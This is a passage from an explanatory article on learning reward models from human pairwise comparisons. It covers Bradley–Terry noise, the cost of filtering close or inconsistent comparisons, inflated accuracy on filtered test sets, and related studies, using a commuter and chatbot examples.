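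The Bradley–Terry reward model did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, it lost more accuracy than a simple classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether that answer won its comparison. An analyst with noisy data can therefore change the model instead of removing comparisons.

Sun and colleagues also compared close and distant pairs by ranking ten answers to each prompt and pairing either the two in the middle or the best with the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often did not improve the choice of answers at all. Random pairs were about as close as the middle ones, so the problem probably affects many real datasets.

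Their own theory suggests the opposite, because it implies that the size of a gap is easier to estimate when the options are close. Raising the probability of a choice from 50% to 51% changes the implied gap by 0.04 noise scales, while raising it from 97% to 98% changes it by 0.42. A small error in the estimated probability therefore shifts the estimated gap about ten times as much for the distant pair. But the best-of-500 test depends only on the order of the answers, and distant pairs have an advantage in learning that order because fewer of their labels are wrong.

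Comparing answers to different prompts largely solved the problem with the middle pairs, because it produced more varied comparisons. In this simulation, an annotator's accuracy depended only on the gap. Real people may find it harder to compare a recipe with an answer to a legal question, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

### Gaps measured by models instead of people

None of these experiments set a threshold from repeated human answers. They measured the gap with a reward model, a chatbot or a language model's ratings. A small gap measured this way does not show that people would reverse their choice, because the model may miss a difference that is obvious to people.

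Different models also give different gaps. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the gaps from a separate reward model and the implicit gaps from a chatbot. Some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative gaps in the reward model. Even two reward models with similar benchmark scores gave different results, with some pairs having a large gap in one and a small gap in the other. Implicit gaps from chatbots of different sizes matched closely, but the chatbots came from the same family and may share the same errors.

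A threshold from one model is of little use with another. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to pairs whose gap is already above a chosen level. The researchers had to set this level at 0.45 for data from Mistral and 0.90 for data from Llama 3 to leave 99.9% of the pairs below it.

In many of the experiments, a model also supplied the preference labels. A reward model that gives the same scores every time never reverses a choice, so filtering its labels cannot remove human inconsistency. Filtering can still usefully remove the reward model's own mistakes. The strongest evidence about human answers comes from Lin and colleagues and from Qi and colleagues' results on the SHP dataset, and these two studies favour opposite filters.

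Human ratings of how strong a preference is are a partial alternative. Chittepu and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 used such ratings to set margins, which made their reward model for helpfulness more accurate, especially when the two answers were clearly different. These ratings come from the person who made the choice, but only asking the same question repeatedly shows how often that person would choose differently.

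### Easier test sets

Filtering can also appear to improve accuracy when the model has learned nothing more, if the analyst removes close comparisons from the test set as well as the training data. The remaining comparisons are easier to predict because people answer them more consistently.

Suppose a test set contains 100 comparisons, half between the train and the bus and half between the bus and the taxi. Even a model that ranks all three journeys correctly can predict only 80% of the answers. If the analyst removes the train–bus comparisons, the same model's accuracy rises to 97%.

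The next model is worse, perhaps because the analyst also dropped the train–bus comparisons from the training data. It wrongly ranks the bus above the train.

| Model | Train and bus | Bus and taxi | Full test set | Filtered test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 62% | 97% | 80% | 97% |
| Train and bus in the wrong order | 38% | 97% | 67% | 97% |

The second model is 13 percentage points less accurate than the first on the full test set, but the two look equally good on the filtered test set. An analyst who compared the first model's 80% on the full set with the second model's 97% on the filtered set would mistakenly report a gain of 17 points.

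On real benchmarks, the choice of questions can change a model's measured accuracy considerably. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, has easy, normal and hard versions that differ in how the better answer's style compares with the worse one's. Liu and colleagues report that their older 27B model scored 88.9% on the easy version, 71.9% on the normal one and 42.1% on the hard one. Its average is 67.6%, but leaving out the hard version would raise it to 80.4%.

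The study of chatbots with memory measured its 72.8% accuracy only on "much better" choices, so for the same reason this figure cannot be compared with the accuracy of a model tested on all judgements. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by testing every reward model on the same unfiltered comparisons, and found that accuracy stayed about the same.

An analyst can guard against this effect by setting the test comparisons aside before filtering and using all of them to test every model. The analyst can also report accuracy separately for close and distant comparisons, since a gain in one group can offset a loss in the other when the two are averaged. Collecting repeated human answers to the test questions would show how much of the remaining error any model could avoid.

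## What is lost when close comparisons are dropped

People's answers to close comparisons are the least reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, these answers provide the most information about how far apart two options are. Dropping them therefore loses information, and how much is lost depends on how well the model describes people's mistakes.

### How much one answer is worth

An analyst estimates the cost difference *d* from how often a person chooses the better option. As *d* grows, the probability *p* of that choice rises at a rate of p(1 − p)/s per euro. The random variation in a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the square of the rate by the variance gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number:

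information about d = p(1 − p) / s²

An answer gives the most information about the cost difference at a tie, where p is 0.5, and the information falls towards zero as the choice becomes certain. This information is proportional to the reversal rate, 2p(1 − p), so a filter that removes the comparisons with the highest reversal rates removes the most informative answers.

For example, 100 answers about the train and the bus give an estimate of the cost difference with a standard error of about 0.41 euros. With 100 answers about the bus and the taxi, the standard error is 1.19 euros, and the analyst would need about 830 answers to match the first estimate's precision.

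This applies only to the size of the difference. Learning which option is better still takes fewer answers when the options are far apart.

### The value of a minute

Suppose the analyst asks whether the commuter would pay *x* euros to save ten minutes. The commuter values a minute at 0.50 euros, so the saving is worth 5 euros and the cost difference is the gap between 5 and *x*. For a tolerated reversal rate of 10%, the threshold is 5.8 euros, and the analyst drops every offer between −0.80 and 10.80 euros. (At a negative price, the faster journey is also the cheaper one.)

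The commuter nearly always accepts the remaining offers below −0.80 euros and refuses those above 10.80. If the analyst treats these answers as certain, the value of a minute must lie between −0.08 and 1.08 euros. The lower limit is useless, because few people would pay to travel for longer, and the upper limit is more than twice the true value.

The range is centred on 0.50 only because this analyst knew the true cost differences. An analyst who started with an estimate of 0.70 would drop the offers between 1.20 and 12.80 euros. The remaining answers would give a range of 0.12 to 1.28, which is centred on the wrong estimate.

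Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining answers recovers a little more information than treating them as certain, because the commuter's occasional mistakes are also informative. The table is calculated for offers spread evenly from −5 to 15 euros.

| Threshold (euros) | Answers kept | Information kept | Questions needed to match 100 unfiltered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 70% | 36% | 280 |
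| 4.1 | 59% | 22% | 460 |
| 5.8 | 42% | 9% | 1,090 |

The loss matters less when the trade-off is larger. Saving 60 minutes is worth 30 euros to the commuter, so the same 5.8-euro threshold removes the offers between 24.20 and 35.80 euros. The remaining answers place the value of a minute between 0.40 and 0.60 euros, a range one-sixth as wide.

### Which pairs to collect

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same principle to reward models. An answer's information about a feature's weight depends on how much the options differ in that feature, as well as on how even the choice is. For the commuter,

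information about the value of a minute = (minutes saved)² × p(1 − p) / s²

The taxi saves 20 minutes over the bus, twice what the train saves, which by itself would make an answer four times as informative. But the choice between the taxi and the bus is so predictable that an answer about them is only half as informative as one about the train and the bus. Asking whether the commuter would pay 30 euros to save 60 minutes would be about 38 times as informative as asking about the train and the bus.

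An analyst should therefore look for pairs of options that differ greatly but are nearly equal in overall value. Answers about two almost identical journeys also split evenly, but they reveal little about what the commuter cares about. But the benefit of a large difference would disappear if the noise scale grew in proportion to the difference.

Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing which chatbot answers to compare, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. Their preferred method, D-optimality, chooses the set of comparisons that gives the most information about all the weights together. It was more accurate and more stable than choosing either the pairs with predictions closest to 50% or the pairs with the largest estimated gaps.

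### Decisions that could go either way

Hard choices can be informative even when people make no random mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied decisions made without knowing the facts. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a negative result from a perfectly accurate test for a dangerous disease, so that decision reveals nothing about the person making it. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the decision-maker weighs public health against individual freedom.

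Another of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be the harm of treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of failing to treat an ill one. The doctor minimises the expected harm by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. If failing to treat is nine times as bad, *c* is 10%. An analyst can find *c* from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

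To estimate *c* to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

number of decisions = ln(2/δ) / (density × ε)

The density measures how common cases are near the doctor's switching point. If cases cover all probabilities evenly, the density is 1, and about 185 decisions are enough to find *c* to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the switching point are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 1,850. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do much better, and that no amount of data is enough if every case is certain.

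If an analyst drops every patient whose probability is within 5 percentage points of the doctor's switching point, the remaining decisions cannot show where in that gap the doctor switches.

The doctor in this model is perfectly consistent, so the result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. It does assume that the analyst knows the probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to doctors who ignore some of the evidence, such as one who considers only blood pressure and heart rate. If the analyst does not know which evidence the doctor uses, a precise estimate requires observing many more decisions.

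### Filtering by gap and filtering by agreement

The effect of filtering on a fitted model depends on how the analyst chooses which comparisons to keep. If the analyst drops comparisons based on a gap known in advance, the filter does not depend on the answers, so the commuter still chooses the better option with probability p in each remaining comparison. With enough data, the Bradley–Terry model therefore recovers the right costs, provided it describes the commuter's choices correctly and the remaining comparisons still link all the options.

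However, this can take a lot of data. If the analyst drops the comparison between the train and the bus, they can learn how the two differ only by comparing each with the taxi. They would need roughly 4,300 answers to these taxi comparisons to estimate the difference as precisely as with 100 direct answers.

Pukdee and colleagues use "connectivity" to mean how well a set of comparisons links the options. In simulations with 16 options, they varied how often the losing option in a pair was very good or very bad. Both extremes reduced connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. Larger gaps between the options' scores improved accuracy, particularly when data were scarce. A filter that keeps only pairs with large gaps can therefore make the remaining pairs easier to rank while weakening the links between options.

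When people do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted model converges to the closest approximation for the pairs in the data. Removing some pairs can therefore change the result, no matter how many answers the analyst collects.

Filtering by agreement distorts the estimates even when the model is right. Suppose the analyst asks every question twice, keeps a comparison only if the two answers match, and counts it once. The commuter chooses the better option both times with probability p² and the worse one both times with probability (1 − p)². Among the comparisons that remain, the odds of choosing the better option are

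p² / (1 − p)² = (p / (1 − p))²

Taking logarithms turns the square into a factor of two, so the fitted log-odds are twice the true ones. For example, if p is 0.7, the true log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The commuter chooses the better option twice in 49% of cases and the worse one twice in 9%. The better option wins 49/58 of the remaining comparisons, or 84%, so the fitted log-odds are ln(0.49/0.09), or 1.69.

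If the analyst filters every comparison this way, all the estimated differences double and the order of the options stays the same. But the commuter appears to have a noise scale of 1 euro instead of 2. The model then predicts a reversal rate of 39% for the train and the bus, when the true rate is 47%. A threshold calculated from this noise scale is half as large as it should be.

Mixing filtered and unfiltered comparisons is worse, because it exaggerates only some of the differences. The analyst can avoid the problem by keeping both answers to every question, even when they conflict. If only the matching answers are available, halving the fitted log-odds corrects the error under the Bradley–Terry model.

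### Preference strength from inconsistent answers

If a commuter's choices are perfectly consistent, we can learn from them how the commuter ranks the three journeys, but not how strongly they prefer one to another. The ranking is enough to recommend one of the three, but choosing between a safe option and a risky one also requires knowing how strong those preferences are.

Suppose the train costs 19 euros, the bus 20 and the taxi 27. A travel app can book the bus or try the train, but the train is full one time in five, and then the commuter has to take the taxi. Trying the train costs 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 27, or 20.60 euros, on average, so the bus is the better choice. If the taxi cost 22 euros instead, trying the train would average 19.60 euros and be the better choice. The order of the three journeys from cheapest to most expensive is the same in both cases.

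Inconsistent answers can supply the missing distances between options. If the noise scale is 2 euros, reversal rates of 47% and 6% imply cost differences of about 1 and 7 euros. Dropping the comparison with the 47% rate because its answers are unreliable would also discard the direct evidence that the train and the bus are close in cost.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same point about systems that learn to act from comparisons. Error-free preferences only rank the outcomes, and a ranking does not generally determine the best action when outcomes depend on chance. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which people see everything relevant and make mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With unlimited data, their choices determine the best course of action.

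*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows an even sharper contrast when the analyst cannot choose the questions and sees only pairs in which one option is better in every respect. The commuter, for example, would always compare a fast, cheap journey with a slow, expensive one. A consistent commuter always picks the first, whatever a minute is worth, so the analyst learns nothing about its value. But if the commuter makes mistakes at the rates that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the pairs differ enough from each other, the analyst can learn the weights from those mistakes.

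Real people are unlikely to provide this information because they rarely make mistakes when one option is plainly better, as the kidney experiments showed.

An analyst who can choose the questions can learn precise values without relying on mistakes in the answers. If a consistent commuter values a minute at between 0 and 1 euro, asking about the midpoint and halving the range each time finds the value to within a cent after seven questions. Ge and colleagues prove that this approach also works efficiently with several features. But it requires closer and closer comparisons, which real people answer almost at random. To handle noisy answers, Ge and colleagues therefore ask each question many times and follow the majority if it is clear.

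Noise in people's answers can help an analyst measure the distances between options, but it can also make it harder to establish their order. Ge and colleagues prove that when the pairs in the data are very close, predicting which option is truly better can require a number of answers that grows exponentially. The same task is easy without noise.

### Strength when each question appears once

Because AI training datasets rarely repeat a question, a reward model has to infer how strong a preference is by generalising between similar comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses other signs of a strong preference. It ranks comparisons by such a sign and trains the reward model to assign larger reward gaps to stronger preferences.

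They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of chatbot answers. When they used agreement between the annotators as the sign of strength, the reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 percentage points. The reward model matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Random rankings did not produce this gain on the benchmark, so the agreement must have carried useful information.

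The result supports keeping contested comparisons and treating them as weak preferences. It does not show that individual annotators were inconsistent, since people with different tastes also disagree. The annotators' own ratings of preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Response times did not help, although people usually decide faster when the options are further apart. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's times were too long and varied because annotators also had to explain their choices and answer other questions. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed a simpler task in which 25 people made 31,854 decisions about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The response time for a single decision contained a small but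 measurable amount of information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself contained almost none.

### Near-certain preferences

A dataset without close comparisons consists mostly of near-certain preferences, and small errors in these can greatly change what a model predicts about other pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over C are the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. Near 0% and 100%, a small change in either of those probabilities is a large change in its log-odds, which shifts the log-odds of A over C by the same amount.

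Suppose the analyst has dropped the comparison between the train and the bus and predicts its result from choices involving the taxi. The true probabilities are 98.2% for the train over the taxi and 97.1% for the bus over the taxi, which imply 62% for the train over the bus. If the estimate for the train over the taxi is off by one percentage point, the prediction falls to 51% when the estimate is too low and rises to 79% when it is too high.

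Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. In their example, people choose B over C 2% of the time. Raising the probability of A over B from 98.01% to 99.99% then raises the prediction for A over C from 50% to 99.5%. (The paper gives 96%, but its own formula yields 99.5%.)

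Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a chatbot by training Llama 3 8B on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one version, the data favoured dogs over cats 99% of the time, favoured cats over birds at a rate that varied from 0% to 100%, and contained no comparisons between dogs and birds. As that rate changed, the chatbot's preference between dogs and birds jumped from almost never choosing one animal to almost always choosing it. Some of the jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli attribute to the chatbot's existing biases or to difficulties in training. The experiment therefore confirms that abrupt changes happen, but only partly confirms the explanation.

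Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken the strongest preferences. Asking people to rank three or more options also reduces the fragility, but costs more. Keeping some close comparisons addresses the problem more directly, because the model then does not have to infer every small difference from two large ones.

### If the noise model is wrong

The case for keeping close comparisons assumes that people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry curve, and much of the evidence contradicts this. People reverse hard trade-offs more often than easy ones even when the cost difference is the same, and some reversals come from indecision or changes of mind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that comparisons reveal preference strength under Bradley–Terry noise, but not under many other forms of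 noise.

Even simple carelessness distorts the estimates. If the commuter answers 10% of questions at random and the analyst does not allow for it, the estimated difference is 0.90 euros instead of 1 between the train and the bus, and 5 euros instead of 7 between the bus and the taxi. The error is larger for the distant pair, so dropping close comparisons would not solve this problem.

Estimates of trade-offs are less sensitive to assumptions about noise than estimates of preference strength. If the commuter accepts an offer of 5 euros for ten minutes half the time, a minute is worth 0.50 euros whatever the exact shape of the noise curve, as long as the commuter chooses the better option more often than not. Close comparisons help the analyst find this point of indifference, even if their reversal rates measure strength poorly.

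However, a habit can shift the balance point. Suppose the commuter likes the usual, slower journey, and this lowers the log-odds of accepting any offer by 0.5. The commuter is then equally likely to accept or refuse at 4 euros, and the analyst concludes that a minute is worth 0.40 euros. With a saving of 60 minutes, the same habit would lower the estimate only to 0.48 euros, which is another reason to ask about large trade-offs.

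Xing raises a more serious objection, which is that an even split may hide a large difference. A chatbot's answer may contain an important error that most annotators do not notice. His model multiplies the true gap in value by a number for attention:

log-odds = default tendency + attention × gap

With no default tendency, a gap of 4 and attention of 0.1 give log-odds of 0.4, so people choose the better answer 60% of the time. A gap of 0.4 and full attention of 1 give the same result. Choices alone cannot distinguish the two cases, even if more people are asked the same question. The information each choice gives about the gap is proportional to the square of attention, so a choice in the first case gives a hundredth as much as one in the second.

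Uneven attention can also put options in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. With moderate noise, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. A wins both its comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. When every pair appears equally often, the model ranks options by their total share of wins, and B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

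An inconsistency threshold would make this error worse. The fitted model puts A and B closest together, so the analyst would drop that comparison first, even though it is the only direct evidence that A is better. A model fitted to the two remaining pairs would predict that people choose B over A 83% of the time, but they actually choose A 60% of the time.

Xing tested whether a single score for each model could account for 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The votes departed from every possible set of scores by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). But the best set of scores described them closely, with a loss of only about 0.003 bits per vote. The votes came from many people with different questions, so differences in taste could explain the misfit just as well as inattention.
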